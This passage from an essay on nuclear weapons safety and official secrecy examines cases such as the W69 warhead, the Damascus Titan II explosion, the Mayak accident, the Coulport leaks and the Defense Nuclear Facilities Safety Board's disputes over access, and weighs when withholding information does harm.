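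The panel recommended installing the modern electrical system throughout the stockpile, and using insensitive explosive and fire-resistant cores in every bomb and cruise missile loaded onto aircraft. It also objected to keeping weapons like the SRAM-A in reserve. In a crisis, crews would load them onto bombers in a hurry, when an accident would be more likely and easier to mistake for an attack.

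The hardest choice concerned the Navy's new Trident II missile. Its W88 warheads sat in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, which used a propellant that could detonate. If someone dropped the missile while loading it into a submarine, the motor might explode and set off the conventional explosive in the warheads. In 1983 the government had chosen conventional explosive to preserve the missile's range with eight warheads aboard. Using insensitive explosive would have meant giving up one warhead, about a tenth of the range, or some of each warhead's yield. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The panel asked for an urgent review but did not recommend an outcome.

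Public attention had made the government respond, but the Pentagon kept the warhead as it was. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a critical review for the activist group Tri-Valley CAREs, reports that officials estimated that changing the explosive would cost more than $3 billion, and that the admiral in charge of the missile told a Senate committee the change would not make it safer.

The panel put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section but published enough for people without clearances to follow its argument. In July 1991, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991) gave Congress a comparison of the safety of American warheads, including those on the Minuteman and Trident missiles. Neither document had to include instructions for building a warhead or defeating its locks.

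### Why it took so long

Cost accounts for much of the delay in modifying the older weapons. A retrofit cost about $100,000 per weapon, and the White House budget office estimated that fixing the Air Force's two most common bombs would take $360 million. The money would have come from the same budget as new weapons, which the armed services wanted more. But cost does not explain why the W69 stayed on alert, since taking the missiles off the bombers required very little money, as Cheney showed in 1990.

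Removing the SRAM-A missiles from the alert bombers did require the Air Force to give up some readiness. Commanders who thought war was a much greater risk than a fire could honestly conclude that the missiles should stay. But they were in a poor position to judge the risk of a fire, because nobody had a reliable estimate of it and some commanders resented the engineers who raised it.

The end of the Cold War made the decision easier. The Berlin Wall had fallen in November 1989, and by the summer of 1990, having fewer missiles on alert mattered much less. Mello argues that retirements and arms control resolved most of the panel's concerns. The Air Force had taken all nuclear weapons off its alert bombers by the end of 1991. But better relations with Moscow cannot explain why Cheney singled out the W69, which he removed more than a year earlier while other nuclear weapons stayed on alert.

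Mello also thought the laboratories, which had lost much of their weapons design work, were promoting safety to protect their jobs and funding. The suspicion is fair, and Peurifoy came to share some of it. A tribute to him by Nukewatch (2019), a New Mexico group critical of the weapons programme, quotes him as saying that the programme's managers now seemed to think their mission was to increase the budget and "protect payroll". But Mello's argument is strongest against expensive new designs for warheads that already had modern electrical safety. He welcomed the retirement of the older weapons, one of the options in the Fowler letter.

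Generals, Pentagon officials and laboratory managers had all seen the burned circuit boards, so secrecy did not hide the faults from the people who could have repaired them. Secrecy does not always delay a repair, either. The Drell panel praised the government for rapidly modifying some nuclear artillery shells after it discovered a serious fault in them, and those shells were just as secret as the W69.

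Secrecy mattered more when officials had reasons to wait. For fifteen years the argument stayed mostly among people who had approved the older weapons, relied on them or would have had to find the money to change them. If they answered a warning by ordering another study, newspapers could not report how long it took, and voters near bomber bases could not ask their members of Congress about it. Schlosser told Nextgov that the engineers could arguably have gone to the press. They would have risked their clearances and possibly prosecution, and would then have lost the access that made their warnings credible.

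Secrecy therefore probably prolonged the delay rather than causing it, though nobody can say by how many years. Withholding the basic fact that the W69 lacked safety features found in newer warheads also seems to have had little benefit. That fact would not have helped another country build a bomb, and a saboteur would still have had to get past the guards and reach the aircraft. In the terms used for weighing secrecy, *B* was small and *C* was not. The government could have kept secret the details of how a burned circuit might arm the weapon while admitting the general problem, as it did in December 1990.

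Reporters could not have found the fault on their own. Spray discovered it by burning parts that no outsider could obtain, Peurifoy and Fowler pressed the case, and Moe and Drell confirmed it using classified evidence. All five were insiders or had clearances. Glenn's question to Peurifoy and the *Post*'s reporting added no engineering knowledge, but made it much harder for the officials who had that knowledge to keep delaying a decision.

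## What happened when the public and emergency services were not told

The W69 was taken off alert bombers before any accident set one off. Silence after an accident can make it worse, because neighbours and rescuers don't know what they are dealing with. How much worse depends on who was in danger and what they could have done with a warning. Silence can also make another accident more likely, because the people responsible face less pressure to fix what went wrong. We can check for this by seeing whether repairs followed once outsiders found out.

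### Damascus, Arkansas

The Titan II was the largest missile the United States ever deployed, with a warhead of about nine megatons. On the evening of 18 September 1980, an airman working on one in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket. The socket fell about 80 feet and pierced a fuel tank. Secrecy did not cause the accident. *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review in The Nation, explains that the Air Force had ordered crews to use a different wrench, but the team was running late and did not have one at hand.

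According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, the Air Force had pulled its own people out by 9 p.m., and its police began evacuating nearby residents about an hour later. The missile exploded at about 3 a.m., throwing the silo's 740-ton door about 600 feet and killing one airman, David Livingston. Another 21 people were injured in the explosion or the rescue. The warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate without leaking radioactive material.

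Residents began leaving about five hours before the explosion, partly because the county sheriff, Gus Anglin, was cautious. He distrusted the Air Force's assurances and cleared a wider area than it had asked for, according to the local magazine 501 LIFE. He had some reason to be wary, because a leak at the same silo in 1978 had sent a toxic cloud across a highway.

The Air Force was much less forthcoming about the warhead. Days later, neither the Pentagon nor the Strategic Air Command would say where it was, or even that the missile had carried one, according to *N-warhead blown clear*, a press report of 22 September in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Governor Bill Clinton said the Air Force had told him that a nuclear explosion could not have occurred, though this comes from a weak source, a copy of the Wikipedia article *1980 Damascus Titan missile explosion* on Kris Yotam's wiki.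 Skip Rutherford, an aide to one of the state's senators, later recalled that Vice President Walter Mondale, who was in Arkansas for a party convention, had to insist before officials would tell him there was a warhead.

Staff at a local radio station asked whether anything radioactive was out there and got no answer. They learned from police scanners that searchers were looking for the warhead. Some residents fled to towns well outside the area.

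The Air Force's silence about the warhead probably caused no injuries. The main dangers were fuel vapour and the explosion, and the right advice for residents was to leave whether or not the missile was armed. If the warhead had broken open, however, police and firefighters would have needed to know which ground and dust to avoid. The Air Force also lost some credibility by staying silent. Its secretary, Hans Mark, said publicly that the warhead could not have gone off in the fire, but people had little reason to trust him when his officers would not admit that the warhead existed.

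### Neither confirm nor deny

The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) requires American officials to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons at any location, even when the location is "thought to be known or obvious". The policy's stated aims are to keep useful information from enemies, strengthen deterrence and protect the weapons from sabotage and terrorism.

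There is a good argument for answering every question the same way. If officials denied having weapons wherever there were none, refusing to comment elsewhere would confirm that weapons were there. This matters most for ships and aircraft, because an enemy may be unable to tell from outside whether they are carrying nuclear weapons. It matters much less for a missile silo, which cannot move and which Soviet satellites could photograph. At Damascus, almost everyone could guess what officials were withholding, so *B*, the harm prevented by withholding it, was close to zero.

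The policy can also hinder planning before an accident. In the 1980s the Navy wanted to base a group of warships in New York harbor, and most of the public comments expressed concern about nuclear weapons. In its environmental statements, the Navy said only that national security prevented it from confirming or denying that the weapons were present (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). Emergency planners would have found no analysis of a weapon accident in those statements. The problem became less pressing after the Navy removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships in the early 1990s, but Larsen and Wirtz (2025) write in *Neither Confirm nor Deny* that the return of a submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile challenges the policy again.

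Congress's inquiry after Damascus recommended changing the policy for accident sites and improving communication with local officials. Under an exception in the current rules, the officer in charge at the scene must confirm that a weapon is present if the public "is, or may be, in danger" from radiation or anything else about the weapon. He may also confirm or deny its presence to calm widespread alarm. This was not optional until recently. The 2015 version of the rules, which the Federation of American Scientists described in *Exceptions to the "No Comment" Rule on Nuclear Weapons* (2015), required officials to speak to prevent such alarm. In an accident abroad, confirming a weapon's presence generally requires the host government's agreement.

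These exceptions would probably cover another accident like the one at Damascus, at least while the warhead was missing. But they depend on an officer deciding that the public may be in danger, and that officer may be relying on people who are sure there is no danger. The abstract of *Nuclear accident and incident public affairs guidance* shows that the Pentagon has had an instruction on informing the public about nuclear accidents since at least August 1967. Officials' reticence in 1980 therefore did not come from a failure to think about the problem.

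The collision over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966 was harder to hide, because wreckage and three hydrogen bombs fell in and around a farming village. American officials acknowledged within days that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, but waited until early March to admit that a fourth bomb was missing. The Navy recovered it from the sea in April, with help from a fisherman who had seen it come down. Meanwhile, villagers living beside plutonium-contaminated fields had little reliable information about the danger.

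### The explosion at Mayak

Withholding information did far more harm at Mayak, a factory in the Urals that produced plutonium for Soviet bombs. It stored highly radioactive liquid waste in underground steel tanks. Radioactive decay keeps such waste hot, so cooling water had to flow around the tanks continuously. The cooling failed in one tank. Soviet specialists wrote decades later that the monitoring instruments were in poor condition and the staff did not correct the fault in time. The liquid slowly boiled away and left dry nitrate and acetate salts, which can explode when mixed.

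A tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Soviet Union on 29 September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire. The chemical explosion, usually estimated at several tens of tons of TNT, threw off the tank's massive concrete lid. Most of the radioactive material fell close by, but roughly a tenth rose in a plume and settled on a strip of countryside about 300 kilometres long. The nearest town was one of those the state kept off public maps, so the accident became known by the name of another town, Kyshtym.

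About 1,100 people in the three worst-affected villages left within about ten days. According to later Soviet figures, their average dose was around half a sievert, roughly what a person receives from natural sources in two hundred years. The authorities moved about 10,000 people in all, but many of them had lived on contaminated land for months, and some for more than a year, before they left. Officials did not tell them what had happened. A regional newspaper described the glow in the sky as the northern lights.

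Openness would not have prevented all of this exposure, since the authorities still had to survey the land and find housing. But much of the later dose came from food, and families who knew this could have avoided local milk and vegetables sooner, or at least understood why officials were destroying their crops. In the terms used for weighing secrecy, *C* was large. The Soviet government had a military reason to hide the factory's purpose and exact location, but it could have warned people about their food without revealing how the factory made plutonium.

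Outsiders learned of the accident mainly from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist who mentioned it in *New Scientist* in 1976. Sir John Hill, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then searched Soviet scientific journals and found many studies of fish, plants and animals in radioactive surroundings. The studies did not explain the source of the radioactivity, but he used the species, the size of the lakes and the dates of the samples to work out roughly where and when the contamination had occurred. The Soviet government publicly acknowledged the accident in 1989.

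The Central Intelligence Agency had been collecting reports of a disaster in the Urals since about 1959, but it released none until 1977, when it released some in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. Critics, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, suspected that it had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry from public alarm. That is possible, but intelligence agencies also routinely hide what they know to protect informants and methods, and the early reports were vague and sometimes contradictory. The released papers do not show which reason mattered most.

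By 1977, publicity could no longer have spared the villagers the worst of their exposure. The silence may have mattered more to engineers elsewhere. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also stored hot, chemically complex waste in tanks, and a detailed account of how a similar tank had exploded could have helped the people managing them.

### When secrecy protects reputations

Schlosser told Nextgov that many of the records he requested were kept secret "to protect bureaucracies from embarrassment". People outside a government usually cannot test a claim like this because they cannot see what it has withheld, but in two cases they eventually could.

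The first case, which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, began in October 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal group. The widows of three civilians sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would disclose the secret mission and equipment.

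On 9 March 1953, the Supreme Court ruled for the Air Force in *United States v. Reynolds* by six votes to three, though no judge had read the report. The ruling formally established the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to withhold evidence from a court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The widows settled for $170,000, according to the ABA Journal.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and one of the victims' daughters obtained a copy in 2000. It contained little about the mission. It attributed the fire to poor maintenance and recorded that the aircraft lacked heat shields the Air Force had ordered to reduce the danger of engine fires. The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, arguing in a petition quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the Air Force had lied. The Court declined. They then went to a lower court, where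 the government denied any fraud (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004). A federal appeals court ruled against the families in 2005. It thought the Air Force could have meant that details of the bomber itself were sensitive, a plausible concern in the early Cold War.

The case therefore does not prove that officials lied. But secrecy can conceal negligence even when officials have a sincere military reason for it, and the judges could have checked for this by reading the report in private. The Air Force already had the report and could learn from it. The lawsuit might have added some pressure to do so, because a public finding that the Air Force had ignored its own maintenance order would have been embarrassing and possibly more expensive.

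### Coulport

The second case concerns radioactive leaks from the Royal Naval Armaments Depot at Coulport, on Loch Long in western Scotland, which stores warheads for Britain's Trident submarines. Most of what the public knows about the leaks comes from *Loch polluted by radioactive waste from nuclear bomb plant*, which the Scottish investigative outlet The Ferret published in August 2025.

Pipes at Coulport burst in 2010, twice in 2019 and twice in 2021. In August 2019 a coupling in a hot-water system failed and released up to 15 cubic metres of water. Staff had handled tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, in the building for more than 30 years. The water picked up tritium and ran into an open drain that apparently led to the loch. Nobody sampled the water until the next day, when most of it had gone, and it took about nine more days for anyone to find that it was radioactive. More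 than a thousand similar couplings were past their design life.

The levels of tritium were very low. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (Sepa) considered the risk from the site's discharges to be "of no regulatory concern", and the Ministry of Defence said there had been no unsafe releases. Silence about this flood therefore probably did no physical harm to swimmers or fishermen. Maintenance at the site, where people handle nuclear warheads, was a more serious problem. A navy review in 2020 found that about half of the components it examined were too old.

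The Ferret first asked Sepa for records of such problems in 2019. *Ferreting out radioactive leaks from Trident* (Kemp, 2025) attributes part of the long delay that followed to a cyber-attack on Sepa. But Sepa also consulted the Ministry of Defence and refused to release most of the files on national security grounds. The Ferret appealed to David Hamilton, the Scottish Information Commissioner, who could read the withheld files.

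In the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Decision Notice 147/2025* (2025), Hamilton described most of the information as general and procedural, and was not convinced that releasing it threatened "anything other than reputations". Much of it concerned poor maintenance. He allowed Sepa to withhold building names, specific locations and the timing of improvement works, which could help an attacker. This division is sensible because a saboteur gains very little from knowing that a pipe burst six years ago but might gain a lot from knowing which building will have contractors in it next month.

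The ministry then asked for more time. In *Compliance with Decisions 147/2025 and 148/2025* (2025), Hamilton explained that he had extended the deadline to 4 August because the ministry told him it had not finished reviewing the files. According to The Ferret's *Navy made legal threats to try and keep nuclear pollution secret*, the navy sent Sepa 130 emails in nine working days and repeatedly warned of legal action. Hamilton rejected most of the navy's proposed deletions but accepted a few, and said he had not felt pressured. Sepa released 33 files on 5 August.

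### Whether publicity led to repairs

Repairs at Coulport started long before the publicity. After an internal investigation and a Sepa inspection, the navy promised 23 improvements in 2020. Two more pipes then burst, and in 2022 Sepa found that many of the improvements were late. By August 2025 Sepa was satisfied that the navy had made substantial improvements, including an extensive programme to replace old components. Earlier disclosure might have made the navy work faster in 2020 and 2021, but there is no direct evidence of this.

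It is also unclear whether the disclosure led to further repairs. A later report, *Navy told to remove radioactive waste from nuclear bomb base*, describes a debate in the Scottish Parliament and demands for an inquiry. It also describes 108 bags of potentially radioactive waste that Sepa found at Coulport in November 2024. Sepa was already urging the navy to remove them before the files came out. *Record £26 billion investment to transform UK naval bases' docking facilities*, a Ministry of Defence announcement from July 2026, describes ten years of spending on naval infrastructure, including on the Clyde. It emphasises new docks and readiness for war, so it is poor evidence that publicity about the leaks had an effect.

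Publicity seems to have worked better when it reached people who could refuse the military something it wanted. After Palomares, Spain stopped American aircraft from carrying nuclear weapons over its territory, which removed the risk of another such crash there whether or not the Air Force agreed. Cheney took the W69 off alert soon after the 1990 newspaper reports, when Congress was already asking questions.

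The effect of Damascus is harder to judge. Some airmen were so worried about the ageing missiles that they met civilian officials anonymously earlier in 1980, according to *Countdown to Disaster*, an exhibit by the University of Arkansas at Little Rock. The Air Force also disclosed 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, a figure The Broken Arrow Project repeats. The congressional inquiry nevertheless found the missile essentially reliable. In October 1981 the government announced that it would retire the Titan II. *In Focus*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, mentions that the retirement was under way by 1983. The explosion attracted enormous attention and probably helped the case for retirement, but the missiles were also nearly 20 years old and the Air Force wanted new ones.

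Embarrassment can also make officials more secretive. When Macmillan withheld the Penney report on the Windscale fire, he gave later officials an example of hiding bad news for diplomatic advantage. Britain's Ministry of Defence has become less open about Faslane, the submarine base near Coulport. It refused a request from The Ferret to describe six events there in 2023 and early 2024 that had released radioactivity or could have. In February 2026 John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, upheld the refusal, citing greater threats from hostile states. The following month he ruled that the ministry could also withhold the average length of submarine patrols, although long patrols may tire crews and make mistakes more likely.

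Edwards may be right that the threats have grown, and he saw confidential evidence that the public has not seen. He also had a lower bar for withholding environmental information than Hamilton did. The UK rule requires only that its release would adversely affect national security, while the Scottish rule requires substantial harm. But The Ferret points out in *Trident problems hidden in 'more volatile world'* that the ministry had published outline accounts of some of the more serious incidents at Faslane in 2018. Nobody has publicly shown that those outlines helped an enemy.

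## Whether cleared inspectors and confidential reporting can replace public scrutiny

A government that will not publish its record of leaks and faults can still show it to inspectors who hold clearances, or let its own staff report mistakes in confidence. Both methods give the facts to people who might act on them without revealing them to an enemy. The W69 gives reason to doubt that this is enough, because it stayed on alert bombers through sixteen years of secret warnings. But most of the people who heard those warnings ran the weapons programme. Outsiders with a legal right to inspect it, or a reporting system that staff trust, might do better.

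### A safety board that can only advise

For four decades, hardly anyone outside the weapons programme inspected American bomb factories. According to AllGov's profile of the *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, press reports of contaminated air, soil and water in the 1980s led Congress to investigate. In autumn 1988, congressional committees released a list of about 30 serious reactor incidents at Savannah River, a South Carolina plant that made plutonium and tritium for warheads. Some dated from the 1950s, and the public had never heard of them. The Energy Department blamed the silence on a habit, dating from the Manhattan Project, of treating any disclosure of an incident as harmful to national security.

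Congress authorised the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) that September. Senator John Glenn, who later took Peurifoy's warning about the W69 to the energy secretary, was one of its main sponsors. According to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), slides by a senior Energy Department official, the Board has resident inspectors at five sites, who watch high-hazard work. The department also sends it more than 3,000 documents a year, and workers and neighbours can bring it safety concerns.

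These inspectors find faults that could make an accident worse. At Pantex, the Texas plant where technicians assemble and dismantle warheads, they noticed cast-iron fittings in new fire-suppression systems for two cells where people work on nuclear explosives. Cast iron tends to break in an earthquake, which could disable the system when a fire is likely. DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) recounts that the Board had raised a similar problem at Los Alamos in 2016. In April 2024 the Board advised the department to warn every site, and the department did so in January 2025.

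The Board's powers are narrow, however. It covers factories, laboratories and waste sites, but not bombers, silos or submarines. The law also excludes naval reactors and the transport of nuclear explosives from its oversight, and gives it no role in the safety of the weapons themselves. If the Board had existed in 1974, the W69 on the alert aircraft would have been outside its authority.

The Board also cannot order the Energy Department to follow its recommendations. The law describes the energy secretary as both operator and regulator of these facilities, and the Board advises him. The Spokesman-Review explains that he can reject a recommendation for any number of reasons, including its cost. After the department rejected a recommendation in 2019 about the tritium buildings at Savannah River, the Board instead required a yearly report on safety improvements there. The department missed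 the report due in April 2026.

The Board has no enforcement powers, so it depends heavily on publication. It posts its letters, recommendations and inspectors' site reports on its website, without the classified details. Ralph Hutchison of the Oak Ridge Environmental Peace Alliance, a group that monitors the weapons plants, told Scientific American that residents have no other way of checking on the department. In October 2017 Frank Klotz, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes warheads, urged the Board to stop publishing inspection reports, but it continued. If it had stopped, its inspectors would have seen just as much, but the department could have ignored their warnings more easily.

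### Plutonium rods at Los Alamos

Inspectors cannot make a site safe if its managers do not act on the inspectors' findings. *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017), an investigation for the Center for Public Integrity, describes how technicians at Los Alamos set eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them in August 2011. A few more rods nearby could have started a chain reaction and killed the people in the room. A supervisor saw the danger and told a technician to move the rods apart, but the safety rules called for everyone to leave at once, because hands and bodies reflect neutrons and make a chain reaction more likely. A more senior official then let others in the room keep working.

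The laboratory made no public announcement. Almost all the engineers responsible for preventing criticality accidents there decided to quit because they thought the managers cared too little about the danger. Officials in Washington noticed the departures, and in 2013 they and the laboratory's director stopped its plutonium work. They expected a brief pause, but parts of the building stayed closed for nearly four years. An internal estimate put the cost as high as $1.36 million a day.

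Unlike the wartime workers at Oak Ridge, the people at Los Alamos had rules about spacing and specialists who understood them. The laboratory was also inspected, and between 2005 and 2016 government agencies, expert teams and its own staff criticised its criticality safety in more than 40 reports. The federal government proposed a fine of more than half a million dollars and then dropped it.

Malone's article came out four years after the shutdown, so publicity cannot have caused it. The shutdown is evidence that officials with access to the facts will sometimes make a very large sacrifice for safety. But years of reports had not made them act, and they did so only after the loss of almost a whole team of specialists. The contractor could reasonably have concluded that a critical report would do it little harm.

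### The dispute over the Board's access

In May 2018, the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which restricted what the department would show the Board. According to ProPublica's *nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018), Board members from both parties thought the order appeared to violate the Atomic Energy Act. Congress responded by narrowing the Secretary's power to refuse the Board's requests. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later found that the department had wrongly claimed the right to decide what the Board needed.

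Relations then improved for a few years. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28* reported that the department refused no requests in 2021. In February 2022 the two agencies signed an access agreement that Congress had told them to negotiate.

The Board then lost its quorum, which requires three of its five seats to be filled. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the Board had lacked a quorum since 31 January 2025, and that only Patricia Lee remained after Thomas Summers left in October. Without a quorum the Board cannot take certain formal actions, though Summers had delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department.

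The Board's staff went on inspecting during the federal shutdown that began that October, when the NNSA sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors continued nuclear operations. Lee (2026) told the energy secretary, Chris Wright, that the Board had kept up its oversight throughout. The Board's inspectors mattered more in those weeks because fewer government safety staff than usual were watching the contractors.

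On 6 January 2026, Lee (2026) told Congress that the department had not formally refused anything in the previous six months. But it had been slow enough to make one review pointless. The NNSA was considering exempting an underground laboratory in Nevada from requirements for fire suppression and for protecting the people inside. Its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. Board staff tried for five months to discuss the exemption, and during that time the agency's leaders conditionally approved it.

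Open refusals soon followed. In a memorandum of 10 March, Sosson and James McConnell of the NNSA told site managers to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority, and to withhold the information in the meantime. On 10 July, Lee (2026) told Congress that the Board's difficulties over access were the most significant in its history. Her letter lists eight explicit denials.

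| What the Board's staff asked for | The reason they received |
|---|---|
| A place on the NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call is for the agency's staff and contractors only |
| Safety and start-up reports from the Nevada site | Released with passages on other facilities blacked out |
| A schedule of updates to the Nevada site's safety analyses | Released with similar deletions |
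| Weekly highlights from Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge | "Deliberative or pre-decisional" |
| Meetings that set priorities for repairing and replacing buildings | Pre-decisional, and largely about other kinds of facility |
| Expert reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | "Intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| Meetings to plan subcritical experiments, which test plutonium without a self-sustaining chain reaction | An "internal review" had decided against it |
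| The schedule for those experiments | It went beyond the Board's mission |

None of these reasons is classification. The inspectors hold clearances, so the department could not easily have used it.

The letter also covers requests that the department neither granted nor refused. The most worrying case involves the electrical testers that technicians connect to nuclear explosives at Pantex. The testers check some of the weapons' safety components, and a faulty one could send stray current into the explosive, the hazard that Spray's group had spent years studying. Board staff asked for 33 documents and met twice with the people responsible. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. By July it had not answered.

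Sosson and McConnell's memorandum is the best statement of the department's side. They wrote that the Board is advisory and has no authority over non-nuclear buildings, civilian work or the safety of atomic weapons. They argued that officials must protect the president's and the Secretary's private deliberations, so the Board should see safety rules only once they are in force. Some career officials also held that the department could leave certain requests unanswered because the Board had no quorum. *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reports that the department did not immediately reply when Exchange Monitor asked about the July letter.

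Some of this is reasonable. Many buildings at a weapons site don't concern the Board, and people may write more frankly when outsiders will not read their drafts. But the Board has the better legal argument. In a letter of 29 April, Lee (2026) quoted the Atomic Energy Act, which requires access to whatever information "the Board considers necessary". The Act excludes weapon safety from the Board's functions, but the next sentence entitles the Board to weapons information it needs for its other work. Congress has also forbidden the Board to publish deliberative material, which would make little sense if the Board could never see any.

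The Board's claim seems sound for the testers too, though this is harder to judge because they are connected to weapons. They belong to the plant, and Pantex counts them among its official safety measures.

In the terms used for weighing secrecy, *B* is close to zero, because people who have clearances and may not publish secrets are unlikely to help a thief. *C* is hard to estimate. Nobody has reported an accident that the missing documents would have prevented, but a flaw in a tester might go unnoticed until an accident happens.

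The refusals came at a bad time. Defense Daily's *GAO*, an article on an October 2026 report by the auditors, says the NNSA's federal workforce had shrunk by nearly 12 per cent while its workload rose to its highest since the Cold War. SRS Watch's *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a campaign group's post that quotes *The Seattle Times*, adds that the department had relaxed some of its standards, including limits on radiation exposure. The group later wrote that a fire released radioactivity at the Savannah River laboratory on 28 October, and that the Board had warned about fire suppression there. If so, the Board had enough access to identify the problem but lacked the power to have it fixed.

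Publicity has not settled the dispute. DNFSB's public *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) says that Board staff and their inspector general raised the refusals with the Nevada office's lawyer on 16 April. Seven months later, on 23 November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases for the site.

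Reporters did get another set of the department's rules released. In January 2026, NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the safety and security orders for experimental civilian reactors. They had shared the new versions with the companies involved but not with the public. The department called them early copies, although the ones NPR obtained were marked "Approved". It published the orders the next month, after NPR filed a freedom of information request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department had already planned to publish them later in the year, so the reporting may only have brought the date forward.

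### The naval reactor programme

The United States Navy's reactors are the best evidence that a secretive organisation can be safe without much public scrutiny. Their designs are secret, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may not inspect the programme. Yet American warships have accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation since 1955, and the Navy says they have never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed anyone's health.

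The programme supplies most of this record itself, but outsiders can partly check it. A serious radioactive release in harbour would be hard to hide, and Japan takes its own radiation readings when American nuclear ships visit. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. It does not count either as a reactor accident, though *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down during the emergency and left the crew without the power to surface. The Navy released much of its *Thresher* inquiry only after a retired submarine captain sued for it in 2019.

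Secrecy cannot explain the good record, because the Soviet navy was at least as secretive and had many reactor accidents. The submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant in 1961, and several men died of radiation sickness after improvising a repair. In 1985 a refuelling accident at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, killed ten people.

The more likely explanation is the way Admiral Hyman Rickover organised the American programme, which he ran for more than three decades. One office is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal and trains the people who run it. Its director normally serves for eight years, long enough to have to deal with the results of his own decisions. The office's representatives at shipyards report directly to the director, and the captains of nuclear ships also write to him. Examiners from outside the ship test the crew regularly and can stop it from operating the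 reactor. Crews must report even small mistakes, and the lessons are shared across the fleet.

The naval reactor programme keeps information from outsiders but passes information about problems to the people who can correct them. This is nearly the reverse of the arrangement that kept Sandia from learning how the Air Force used its bombs. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also reviewed the designs of new naval reactors. In 1991 the GAO looked into complaints about the programme's laboratories and judged their environmental, health and safety practices adequate.

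These checks catch some misconduct, though not always quickly. In 2007 a review found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped tests of the reactor's water chemistry and invented the results. The Navy punished them, removed the captain and announced what had happened.

The naval programme's influence on its suppliers is less reassuring. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution spilled at Nuclear Fuel Services, a factory in Tennessee that makes naval fuel. Some of it ran towards the pit of a lift shaft, where enough could have collected to start a chain reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew about the spill but did not tell the public for more than a year. In 2004, after consulting the naval programme, it had begun withholding nearly all its documents about the factory. People living nearby therefore had no chance to ask whether the company should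 keep its licence. Members of Congress objected, and the Commission changed the policy in 2007.

The naval case shows that strong internal checks can provide much of what people hope to get from public scrutiny. But it is hard to copy, because the programme has one kind of machine, one powerful office and crews who live within metres of the reactor. The people who run it also have good reason to fear public opinion, since an accident in one foreign port could get their ships barred from many others.

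### Inspection grades and the British regulator

The armed forces inspect their own nuclear units, and until 2017 the public could usually learn whether a base had passed. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that a missile unit at Minot in North Dakota had done so badly in one part of an inspection that its commanders suspended 17 launch officers. Another missile unit, at Malmstrom in Montana, failed a safety and security inspection that August. These and other stories led Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to order two reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014.

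The reviewers found problems that a pass-or-fail grade could not have shown. Crews maintaining about 450 missiles at three bases had been sharing one set of the wrenches needed to attach warheads, sending it between bases by FedEx. Hagel announced this himself and bought more sets. Cleared experts had found the problem, but bad publicity had prompted their review, and a public summary made the fix hard to postpone.

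The same reviews produced a secret recommendation to stop releasing the grades. When the Associated Press reported the change in July 2017, the Pentagon explained that enemies might learn about weaknesses. That is a reasonable concern when a base has just failed on security, because its guards may still be unprepared, but a much weaker one when the failure involved maintenance procedures or the result is two years old. The Pentagon could have released safety grades separately, or withheld each failing grade until the unit passed again.

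Britain made a similar choice at about the same time. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, an office within the Ministry of Defence, had published annual reports for about a decade, in which it repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear engineers. That information was more useful to a parliamentary committee than to a saboteur. The ministry stopped publishing the reports after the 2014–15 edition, citing national security. The regulator kept its access, but its findings now go mainly to the ministry, which pays for the remedies. Outsiders learned what they know about Coulport from a different regulator's files.

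Another British regulator shows that a government can publish much more than this about a warhead factory. The civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses Aldermaston, where Britain makes warhead components, and posts summaries of its inspections there. In 2012 it ordered the site to deal with corroded steel in a building that handled enriched uranium, and told the public. It can also prosecute, so it needs publicity less than the American Board does. In 2018 a court fined the site's operator £1 million after an electrical accident burned a worker.

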